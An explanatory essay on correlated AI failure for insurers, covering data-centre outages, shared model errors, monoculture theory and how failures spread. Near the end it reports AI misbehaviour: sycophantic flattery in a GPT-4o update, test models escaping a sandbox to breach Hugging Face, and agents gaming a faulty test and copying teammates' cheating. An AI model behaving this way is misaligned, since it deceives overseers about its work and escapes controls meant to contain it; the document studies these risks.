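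Laux and colleagues propose that insurers ask how widely a company has deployed AI, which other systems it can reach, and whether it assists staff or replaces them. They expect many of the answers to be wrong or incomplete, even from companies that try to be accurate, because the use of AI changes so fast. They recommend frequent observation from inside the company, with its consent. Ramp's payment records show why one questionnaire isn't enough. Customer-service teams accounted for 0.8% of the AI spending that Ramp could classify in June 2026 and 13.3% in October, when engineering teams still accounted for 72%. A company that truthfully said in June that it used AI only for programming might have had a chatbot dealing with its customers by the autumn.

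### A storm over a data centre

Location still matters for data centres, because a model that serves the whole world runs in particular buildings. Swiss Re's *Data centers* estimates that about two-fifths of American data-centre capacity could end up in places where tornadoes are common, and over a quarter where large hail often falls. Texas and Virginia together have over 40% of the country's current and planned capacity, according to another Swiss Re analysis. Operators build where land and power are cheap. A single modern campus can cost about $50 billion to replace.

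None of these percentages is the share that one storm could destroy. Texas and Virginia are more than a thousand kilometres apart, and a tornado leaves a narrow track. Swiss Re is concerned that the campuses within a cluster stand so close together that one severe storm could hit several. They may also share an electricity grid, so they could all lose power even if the storm damaged only one. For a property insurer, this would be a familiar kind of large regional loss.

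If a storm cut the power to several data center campuses in northern Virginia and rain got through the roofs to the equipment, customers elsewhere could lose service the same afternoon. A logistics company in Brazil whose AI system runs only on those machines would lose it at once. A clinic in Kenya might lose service even though its model runs in Ireland, if the provider checks every customer's login on a server in Virginia. The provider would then move what work it could to its other sites. If those sites couldn't handle the extra load, customers who never depended on Virginia would get slow answers or none.

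How much of this happens depends on the provider's spare capacity. Let f be the share of the provider's computing power that the storm removes, and u the share that customers were using beforehand. The surviving sites can carry all the work if u is no greater than 1 − f, and otherwise only (1 − f)/u of it. A provider that loses a fifth of its capacity while running at 75% can still serve everyone. If it was running at 95%, it can serve only 0.8/0.95, or 84%, of requests, so about one in six fails, possibly on another continent.

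Providers in late 2026 were probably nearer the second case. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that all three of the largest clouds were short of capacity in the third quarter. Epoch AI points out that a lot of the world's AI computing power isn't used by the leading developers, but most of that power is presumably in use for other work, and its owners may have no copy of the model that failed. A developer that trains new models on some of its own chips has a better reserve, because it can pause the training and use those chips to serve customers.

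Idle machines help only if the provider has set them up with a working copy of the model and the customer's data, and a login system that doesn't depend on the damaged site. The law may also bar a German hospital from sending patient records to a spare data centre in another country. If a provider has arranged all this and kept enough capacity free, the losses from a storm in Virginia would be limited to property in the United States.

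### Guy Carpenter's objection

Some insurance analysts doubt that AI creates this sort of shared dependence. In 2025, analysts from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter argued at an actuaries' meeting in Toronto that AI alone doesn't create the kind of single point of failure that worries catastrophe modellers, according to Actuarial Review. Modellers use the term for a component whose failure could disrupt a large swath of companies at once. Rich McCauley of Guy Carpenter said that AI's footprint wasn't broad enough for that, or didn't affect companies' revenue enough. Two leading modelling firms, CyberCube and Cyence, agreed.

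The Toronto argument can be reconciled with an earlier paper, Guy Carpenter's *Artificial Intelligence*, which calls an AI vendor "a single point of failure for all customers using their AI models". A vendor's failure can affect all its customers without causing a catastrophe, if it has too few customers or they don't depend on it enough. The Toronto argument is therefore a judgement about how companies used AI in 2025, and it has to be checked again as use grows.

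The claim about footprint is out of date. About one in 25 businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic at the start of 2025, compared with nearly one in two by October 2026. CyberCube's view has also changed. In its 2026 report, Laux and colleagues describe thousands of organisations relying on a handful of foundation models, and they list a flawed model version among the possible single points of failure.

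The claim about revenue is better supported. The median business on Ramp spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI, too little to suggest that its income would collapse without it. Price is an imperfect measure of dependence, since a company could rely on a cheap model to release all its payments. Still, losing one developer's models for a day would probably be a nuisance for most firms in late 2026. It would be much more serious for the top 1%, who spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month.

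### When switching helps

Customers who can change providers quickly are less exposed to problems at any one of them. In a discussion of coding tools, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between the two companies' models as minimal. A programmer can switch by opening a rival's tool, but the hospital in the example would have to wait for its vendor, because only the vendor can change the model behind the notes software, and it would first have to check that the new model drafted notes safely.

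Many large companies already use Claude alongside OpenAI's models, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Whether this protects them depends on how they divide the work, which can't be determined from their bills. Suppose each model has a 1% chance of failing in a given week, independently of the other. If either can do the whole job, work stops only when both fail, a one in 10,000 chance. If one model runs customer service and the other runs purchasing, the chance that at least one department stops is about 2%, twice the risk with a single provider.

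A tested backup can also fail when everyone needs it at once. If two developers handle equal amounts of work and an outage moves half of one's work to the other within an hour, the second developer's load rises by 50%. Switching providers doesn't help with errors that nobody has noticed or that both models share.

### When downloading helps

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, so a company can run its own copy. Matthew Berninger, the security specialist whom Actuarial Review quotes on criminals' use of AI, compares using a hosted model to visiting a shop and downloading one to taking a delivery. If the provider goes offline, companies that rely on its hosted model lose access to it. A company running a downloaded copy can carry on, but any bug or back door in the model is now inside its own systems.

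A company that runs a downloaded copy therefore doesn't depend on the developer's servers, and the developer can't change or withdraw that copy overnight. But the company still shares the model's faults with everyone else who downloaded it, and no single provider can correct every copy. Guy Carpenter's paper mentions more than 100 malicious models on the sharing site Hugging Face. It also describes a December 2022 attack that tampered with PyTorch, a free library many AI developers use, in which the malicious code was downloaded at least 2,300 times.

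By mid-2026, downloadable models had done little to reduce dependence on the big developers. The best evidence comes from businesses that use model-serving platforms, which run downloadable models for customers and also sell access to closed ones. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that 96.4% of those businesses also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. A company that uses a downloadable model through such a platform isn't running its own copy, so it still depends on an outside provider.

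### American and Chinese suppliers

The division between American and Chinese suppliers may be the clearest limit on a single worldwide failure. China has its own developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and its own clouds. Alibaba took 4% of worldwide cloud spending in the third quarter of 2026, and the Chinese foundry SMIC had 5.4% of foundry revenue in the second quarter, close behind Samsung's 5.9%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Those shares are small, but a shop in Hangzhou that runs an Alibaba model in an Alibaba data centre should keep working through any failure at Anthropic or Amazon.

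The division between American and Chinese AI protects an American company less than it might expect. If the company uses a Chinese model through a platform that runs in Virginia, it would still lose service if a storm knocked out the data centers there. The hardware isn't fully separate either, because Chinese customers own some of Nvidia's chips, according to Epoch AI.

For companies in other countries, a supplier from the other bloc also offers some protection against a government ordering a model's withdrawal. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model in June 2026, customers had had it for only three days, so few can have depended on it. An order against a model that companies had relied on for a year would do far more damage. A shipping firm in Jakarta could keep working if it had a tested Chinese fallback, but a second American provider might have to obey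 the same order.

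## Measuring whether different models fail together

Researchers can measure how often separately built models make the same mistakes. An insurer needs to know this before it treats customers of different developers as separate risks. For example, a Chinese fallback model would keep the Jakarta shipping firm working after an American order withdrew its usual model, but it wouldn't help if both models misread the same customs form.

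### Comparing joint failures with chance

The basic test is to give two models the same 1,000 tasks and count how many both fail. If each model fails 10% of the tasks and their failures are independent, both should fail 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, which is ten tasks. If both fail 60, joint failures are six times as common as they would be by chance. The correlation between their failures is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess, which would occur if the models failed exactly the same tasks. Here that is (0.06 − 0.01)/(0.10 − 0.01), or about 0.56. A company using the second model to check the first would catch 40 of the first model's 100 failures, instead of the 90 it would expect if the failures were independent.

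Software engineers used this method long before language models. Some hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, then running every version and taking the majority answer. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. They gave 27 programmers at two universities the same specification, for software that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and ran the programs on a million random cases. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

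*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the programmers. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed initial screening. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the failures came from the same mistake in geometry. The specification required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Agents from different developers, working in different programming languages, made this mistake.

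Two models can fail together more often than chance would predict, even when they have nothing in common, because some tasks are hard for everyone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) sets out the mathematics, which Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee developed in 1985. If a(x) and b(x) are the two models' chances of failing on task x, and their failures on any given task are independent, then the joint failure rate is E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b). The covariance is positive when the tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. For example, if neither model ever fails on half the tasks, and each has a 20% chance of failing on any task in the other half, then each fails on 10% of tasks overall. Multiplying those overall rates predicts joint failure on 1% of tasks, but the models fail together on 4% of the hard half, which is 2% of all tasks.

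### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

Critics of algorithmic monoculture often compare it to farming, where a single disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can do harm without such a shock. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates, and chance decides which firm goes first. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own judgement.

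If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it made its own ranking, it might prefer someone the first firm had overlooked. Under the theorem's assumptions, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. An independent ranking therefore has some value even if it is slightly less accurate. But each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. For some levels of accuracy, both then hire worse people on average than if each had relied on its own judgement.

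The theorem doesn't apply to every improvement, because a sufficiently accurate algorithm is worth sharing. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Slightly worse hiring isn't a disaster, but the same incentive exists where failures could be disastrous. Each organisation can have good reason to choose the most accurate model even if all of them would be safer with some variety.

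### Shared mistakes in language models

Kleinberg and Raghavan assumed that both firms could use a single algorithm, but buying from different developers may not avoid the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that different models often give the same wrong answers. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, covering 349 and 71 models. On the smaller one, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the larger one, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

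Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models. On the smaller leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate of agreement by about two percentage points, while having two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average raised it by more than 13. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Such a close match suggests a common ingredient, so this test might help an insurer find a shared supplier not named in any contract.

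Joint failure and agreement on wrong answers are different measures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports how often both models fail when at least one does and, separately, how often they give the same wrong answer when both fail. If two hospitals' models recommend different wrong doses, both hospitals may harm patients, so an insurer should count a joint failure. But someone comparing the two doses would see that at least one must be wrong, which the comparison wouldn't reveal if the models had made the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

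Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are usually right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) therefore subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. The adjusted score is (observed − expected)/(1 − expected), which is zero for independent models and one for models whose results always match. Their measure extends this score by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and accounting for each model's confidence. They found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

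More recent work suggests that switching providers may make little difference among the strongest models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, and 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between leading models and downloadable ones was only 0.07.

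Forecasting produced a much higher figure. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" outcome on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and each question's outcome is the same for every model. The errors of two forecasters who answered 50% every time would be perfectly correlated, even if they shared no false beliefs. The 0.77 therefore partly reflects events that nobody could have predicted.

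Spiro also checked whether people's forecasts moved closer to the models' after ChatGPT appeared. They did, but forecasters' gradual approach to the right answer explained the shift. With only 179 questions, the study had about a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated, so it can't rule out a small influence.

### Hard questions and shared flaws

Models can fail together because they share flaws or because the questions are hard, and most of these studies don't separate the two causes. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards, accounting for each question's difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

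That doesn't prove the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it will just look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share designs and training data, the errors hardly seemed correlated. The correlation appeared as they added models from other developers that could answer some of the questions. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of agreement.

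If every model misreads blurred X-rays, hospitals with different models could all face lawsuits. An insurer has to pay the claims whether the fault lies in how developers trained the models or the images contain too little information. The cause matters more when the hospitals look for a remedy. A different model might help if the fault is in the training, but hospitals need better images if the information is missing.

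Models sometimes appear to fail together because the test is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. On one of them, every model chose the same "wrong" answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

Comparing models in pairs can also miss how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models each fail 10 of 100 tasks, and every pair fails two tasks in common. The pairwise results would be the same whether all three models failed the same two tasks or each pair shared a different two, with no task that all three failed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and reports tests of 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise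 results predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, but even the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, 3.0%, is above the prediction.

### From a shared mistake to a shared bad day

A benchmark gives every model the same questions, but companies normally face different ones. Suppose 1,000 companies use models that all fail on the same 1% of cases. If each company handles one unrelated case a day, about 10 fail on a typical day, and an insurer can pool the losses. If they all handle the same case each day, all 1,000 fail together on about one day in a hundred.

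Correlated mistakes become a global event only when many systems face the same difficult case at once. News, a change in the law, a new disease or a piece of malicious text could cause this. Even after an insurer has measured how similar its customers' models are, it still has to ask what could trigger their shared mistakes at the same time.

### Seven models in a simulated market

Financial markets regularly give many traders the same information at the same time. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, used simulated markets to study how AI traders respond to it. They first gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they averaged five responses per scenario and subtracted the part that the price gap explained, such as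 buying more of an asset when its price was below its true value. They then measured how similar the remaining behaviour was between the models in each of the 21 pairs.

Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. Ross and colleagues measured capability with two general scores, one based on people's preferences between chatbots and one on a test of knowledge and reasoning. Capability and shared provider together explained 48% of the variation in how alike pairs behaved with the first score and 58% with the second. Only capability was a significant predictor, whichever score was used.

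They then worked out how much variety a larger group of models would add. If each of N models has remaining behaviour with variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum contains N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²]/N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

This is the square of the formula for the houses on the hillside, with trading models in place of insurance policies. As N grows, the models' separate quirks cancel out, and the result falls toward ρσ² but not below it.

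Ross and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Averaging ten models would reduce the variance to about 0.011, and averaging a hundred would barely reduce it further. If the models were independent, averaging a hundred would reduce the variance to 0.0002.

Similar behaviour can help a market. In the next experiment, AI traders dealt in a single asset alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. As AI traders replaced random ones, the price followed the true value more closely, because the models made the same correct trades. When every trader except the market maker was AI, the average gap between price and value was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model.

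Ross and colleagues then gave every AI trader eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. When the true value rose from 100 to 120, a trader who believed this would have valued the asset below 100 and sold when it should have bought. In markets with only AI traders, the pricing error reached five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Gemini traders moved the price in the right direction 68% of the time, Claude Haiku traders 54% and Claude Sonnet traders 42%. With mixed, neutral commentary, all three moved it in the right direction every time.

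The finding about providers is the least secure part of the study. An appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so at most four pairs can have shared a provider. Only a very large effect would show up in so few pairs. Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that a shared developer did increase agreement. The 21 pairs also overlap, because each model appears in six of them, so the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of the link with capability. That link is still credible, because Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found the same pattern with many more models. Some of the shared behaviour may have been a sensible response to price trends or analysts, so the floor may reflect more than shared error.

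The false-commentary experiment mainly shows how a shared trigger works. The commentary told the traders to act on the lower estimate, and nothing in it contradicted the claim. Each simulated market used only one model, so the experiment couldn't test whether a mixture of models would have resisted better. The markets also had no human traders and no exchange officials to stop trading, and Ross and colleagues ran each condition only three times. An insurer couldn't use the result to estimate how likely a market crash is, but it does show that the same traders can steady a market or disrupt it, depending on the information they share.

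### Lost jobs and lost warehouses

Some objections to monoculture concern fairness more than disaster. If every employer uses the same model, an applicant whom it misjudges might find no work. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 companies that each used a model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. Even when the companies used different models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the companies had chosen independently, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

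Raghavan, who co-wrote the hiring theorem, has since argued with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that this objection fails for jobs. They point out that if the number of jobs and candidates is fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether employers use one algorithm or many. With three candidates and two jobs, one person misses out. If the rankings are random, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out, whether the firms share a ranking or use separate ones. An applicant whom the first firm rejects can still get the second job, because the first firm's favourite is no longer available.

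In another of Kim and colleagues' simulations, monoculture even helped the applicants who found jobs, who got ones they liked better when all the companies used the same model. The strongest candidates received several offers and could choose between them.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that a variety of algorithms can pool more information and give unfamiliar kinds of candidates more of a chance. They reply that one combined algorithm could do at least as well, though they aren't sure building one is practical.

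The argument about jobs doesn't extend to disasters, because the number of losses isn't fixed. When the Fahrenheit fault spoils the stock in one warehouse, no other warehouse becomes safer. Evidence of unfair exclusion is also poor evidence of a coming disaster. An applicant rejected by twenty companies over three months may have suffered a serious injustice, but those rejections aren't an emergency for civil-protection planners.

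Lending could involve both problems. A bank may lend to everyone whose score passes a threshold, so a shared error can reduce the total number of loans as well as change who gets them. If a news report led many banks' models to misjudge the same industry in the same week, sound companies in several countries could lose credit at the same time.

### Whether mixing models helps

Voting among several models helps less than it would if they failed independently. The 48 programs that Ron and colleagues tested failed an average of 387 of the million cases. Taking the majority answer from every possible group of three lowered the average to 131. Voting reduced the worst result most, from 10,469 failures for the worst single program to 419 for the worst group. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so a company that could identify one of those wouldn't have needed to vote.

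Other studies found that voting didn't beat the best single model. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting gave less than half the improvement that would be possible if the models failed independently. No combination of models outperformed the best one, though mixing different models worked better than using one model repeatedly. On the Colombian law questions, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user wouldn't have known which one to believe.

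These results are about how one company can get the best answers. A planner's problem is different because variety between companies can make a total failure less likely, even if it makes the average answer worse. Consider 1,000 hospitals that can choose between two models. In any year, model A has a 1% chance of a serious fault that harms every hospital using it, and model B has a 2% chance. If all the hospitals choose A, faults harm an average of ten hospitals a year, but each year there is a 1% chance that a fault harms all 1,000. If half switch to B, the average rises to 15.

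If the faults are independent, the chance that all the hospitals suffer harm in the same year falls from 1% to 0.02%. But if B also fails in half the years when A does, the chance falls only to 0.5%. Whether the additional average harm is worth accepting therefore depends on how often the two models fail together.

Having different vendors is only weak evidence that two models will fail on different tasks, because the vendors may train them on overlapping public data. Ghanem recommends measuring joint failures for each kind of fault, using tasks with known errors, and repeating the test whenever someone changes or updates either model. Hospitals would need to test with their own kinds of patient notes, since two models that fail on different mathematics problems may still misread the same prescription.

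People and ordinary software may add more variety than another AI model. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) paired programs written by people with programs written by AI. On one programming exercise, these mixed pairs improved reliability about 6,300-fold, roughly twice as much as pairs of AI programs. Some mixed groups did better than they would have if their programs failed independently, because the AI programs tended to work where the human ones failed. The benefit was much smaller with models that run on a user's own computer. These were short programs with clear right answers, so the figures don't carry over to a nurse checking a dose. But they suggest that a human check can catch errors that a second model would miss.

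### What new data can fix

Developers could also try to make their models fail on different cases. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied how well this can work when all the models learn from one dataset. They calculated the chance that k models, each making a yes-or-no decision such as whether to approve a loan, all misclassify the same person.

Training each model on its own independent dataset would solve the problem. If each model has a chance q of misclassifying the person, the chance that all k models do so is qᵏ. With q at 10%, three models would all fail once in a thousand times.

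When models share a dataset, whether they all fail the same person depends on the cause of the error. Many training methods make random choices, and an unlucky one can cause the error. Training again on the same data can then produce a model that is right about that person. Cohen and colleagues proved that for one class of training methods, the chance that every model fails shrinks exponentially as developers add models. But if the data contain nobody like this person, training again won't help, because every model lacks the same information.

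For that second cause, they proved that keeping the chance that all the models fail at or below γ requires, in the worst case, an amount of data that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ), however many models the developers train. For example, if one patient in 1,000 has a medical condition, a random set of 1,000 records has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of including no one with it. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 records, and reducing it to 0.01% takes about 9,200.

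The proof covers simple classifiers and doesn't measure how often today's language models share a blind spot, but it explains why having many vendors can offer little protection. Twenty companies that train diagnostic tools on the same records could all miss the same condition. The calculation assumes that each new record is a random draw from the whole population. If the companies buy more records from the same few city hospitals, and patients with the condition mostly go to rural clinics, all twenty tools may keep missing it.

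## Tracing how a failure spreads

Companies can share an unnoticed weakness for years before it harms any of them. The number eventually harmed depends on how the failure spreads from one company to the next and whether anyone can stop it in time.

| Route | Carrier | Speed | Where someone can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update sent to all users | The provider's servers | Minutes to hours | At the provider, before full release |
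| A flaw in widely copied software | The same code in many products | Unnoticed for years, then minutes to days once attackers use it | On each machine, when its owner installs a fix |
| An automated attack | The attacker's tools, working through many targets | About five weeks in the FortiGate case | At each target's login |
| Agents or markets that react to one another | The records, messages or prices they all read | Seconds to minutes in markets | At the shared record or the exchange |

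### One update for every customer

A company that uses a hosted model doesn't install anything when the model changes. Its software sends each request to the provider, whose servers route it to a version of the model. If the request specifies a dated version, the company keeps that version until the provider retires it. If the request specifies the latest version, the provider can switch to a new one between one request and the next, in every country where it has customers.

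OpenAI released a bad update of this kind in April 2025. The new version of GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on a Friday and began restoring the old version the following Monday. The restoration took about a day because OpenAI went slowly to avoid causing new faults. ChatGPT users around the world therefore had the faulty version for several days. Flattery is a mild fault, but a faulty model that approved payments could have approved bad ones for just as long.

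Customers who name a dated version are safe from this sort of change, but they can still be affected by faults in the software around the model, such as the provider's login system or content filters, which every version may share.

### The argument over Windows

A flaw in widely copied software is on every machine that runs it before anything goes wrong. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues argued that Microsoft's dominance had made this a danger to society, citing an estimate that Windows made up 94% of operating systems sold to American consumers in 2002. If nearly all computers have the same flaws, a worm, which is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, is likely to work on the next computer it reaches. In January 2003, the Slammer worm used a flaw in Microsoft's database software to infect more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes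 (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003).

Geer and colleagues distinguished spare equipment from varied equipment. A backup generator protects a hospital against a random breakdown, but a backup computer with the same flaw as the first doesn't help against an attack that can reach both. They wanted governments to push for more than one operating system. A trade association that had long campaigned against Microsoft published the report, though the association said the conclusions were the authors' own. Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after co-writing it, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

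Critics replied that variety would only give attackers more targets. In Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, the analyst Gartenberg said that any popular system attracts hackers, and that the real weakness is the connections between computers. He pointed out that Macintosh users had plenty of viruses when Apple's market share was in double digits.

Simple arithmetic shows that both positions are partly right. Suppose each infected computer reaches k others before someone cleans it, and a share s of those have the flaw. Each infection then causes about k × s new ones, and the outbreak grows if that number is above one. With k at 2, cutting s from 94% to 40% lowers the number from 1.88 to 0.8, and the worm dies out. With k at 1,000, the same cut lowers it from 940 to 400, and the worm still reaches almost every computer with the flaw. Variety can therefore stop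 an outbreak only if each infected computer reaches few others. On the internet, where each can reach many, variety still protects the computers that run other software, and Gartenberg's objection doesn't apply to that benefit.

Microsoft later added some variety within Windows. In March 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code, so an attack written for one machine would be less likely to work on the next. Geer told CIO Insight that he felt "total vindication". The method makes certain attacks harder, but it doesn't protect against stolen passwords or ordinary bugs.

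### Whether AI makes software more alike

Laux and colleagues expect AI-assisted programming to make common code libraries ubiquitous, so a flaw in one would reach more companies. They give no measurements, and the studies that measure similarity don't clearly support this prediction.

*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of 50 long-lived open-source projects from 2021, 2024 and 2026. By 2026 all 50 showed traces of AI coding agents. Functions in the 25 Java projects had become less alike, while similarity in the 25 Python projects hadn't changed significantly. But the study compares functions with others in the same project, and an insurer worries about similarity between different companies' programs. Two banks' programs could grow more alike even as the code inside each became more varied.

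Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, compared 61,565 programs that different contestants had published for 285 competitions on Kaggle, a site where programmers compete to solve the same data problem. After ChatGPT's release, the wording of their code became more alike, but he found no such change in their approach to the problem. The most striking convergence was in the random seed, an arbitrary number that lets a programmer repeat a result exactly. By May 2026, 91.9% of the programs that set a seed used 42, a reference to a joke in a Douglas Adams novel.

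Burtch's explanation is that people tell the AI which method they want and leave the other choices to it, so those choices converge on the model's defaults. Most of the convergence was in variable names and in the code for loading and plotting data, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm stayed varied. But contestants have an incentive to be different. A programmer at an insurance company who only wants to fix a bug may leave the method to the AI as well, and Burtch expects more convergence in that kind of work.

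A thousand programs that load their data with the same faulty library share a security flaw, even if their variables all have different names, whereas all using the number 42 gives them no such flaw. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) warns that models may keep recommending familiar libraries over better alternatives. It also cites early evidence that coding agents use a wider range of libraries in established projects. Counting the exact libraries and versions that companies share, before and after they adopted AI, would provide much better evidence than either similarity study.

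### The FortiGate break-ins

In early 2026, a criminal used AI tools to break into more than 600 FortiGate devices. The tools did roughly what the criminal asked, and no AI system had to fail for the break-ins to succeed. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, reconstructs the campaign from plans, scripts and victims' data that the attacker left on a publicly accessible server.

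After guessing a device's password, the attacker's software copied settings that contained more passwords and a map of the network behind the device. The attacker used these to enter some organisations' internal networks, then took complete sets of login details and targeted the backup servers. Criminals often do this before locking a victim's files and demanding a ransom.

The campaign ran from 11 January to 18 February and compromised about 15 devices a day. That is quick for an individual or small group of modest skill but very slow compared with Slammer, because the attacker's own tools had to reach each device and the victims' machines didn't pass the attack on. Thirty-nine days leaves time for a warning, and AWS did share its findings with partners, but it didn't publish them until 20 February, according to Cybersecurity Dive, two days after the last activity it had observed.

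Each target could also block the attack on its own systems. The attacker mostly failed against systems with up-to-date software or closed entry points, and moved on to easier victims. An AI provider would have had less success stopping the attacker, who used at least two providers and could have switched to another if one had banned them. But some victims weren't independent. AWS saw clusters of devices that seemed to belong to one large organisation or to a contractor that ran networks for several clients, so one contractor's weak password may have exposed all its clients.

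AWS could read this attacker's plans because the attacker was careless, so the case can't show how common such campaigns are. Up-to-date software won't always be enough protection, either. Laux and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test found previously unknown flaws, escaped from a sealed environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. An attacker with that ability wouldn't need to look for weak passwords.

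### Agents that copy one another

Bad behaviour can spread among AI agents that work together because they read each other's output. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, fixing the design and predictions before running each one. The agents got programming problems with one wrong test, which correct code always failed. Their instructions forbade them to cheat by writing code just to pass that test, but allowed them to stop and explain what was wrong.

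When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but 94% did when a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result. Removing the "accepted" label reduced cheating considerably but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. Rejecting a bad entry is therefore a poor safeguard if other agents can still read it.

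Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. On one problem, 11% of the remaining 191 agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% did three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

The planted cheater can't have caused all the cheating. It had only six neighbours, so at most 3% of the 191 agents could have seen its work by the first round, when 11% cheated. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did with an empty record. This suggests that seeing honest work fail led some of the others to cheat. The gap between 44% and 2% may also be partly due to conditions that encouraged both an agent and its neighbours to cheat. The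 experiments that changed only what an agent saw are better evidence that cheating spreads between agents.

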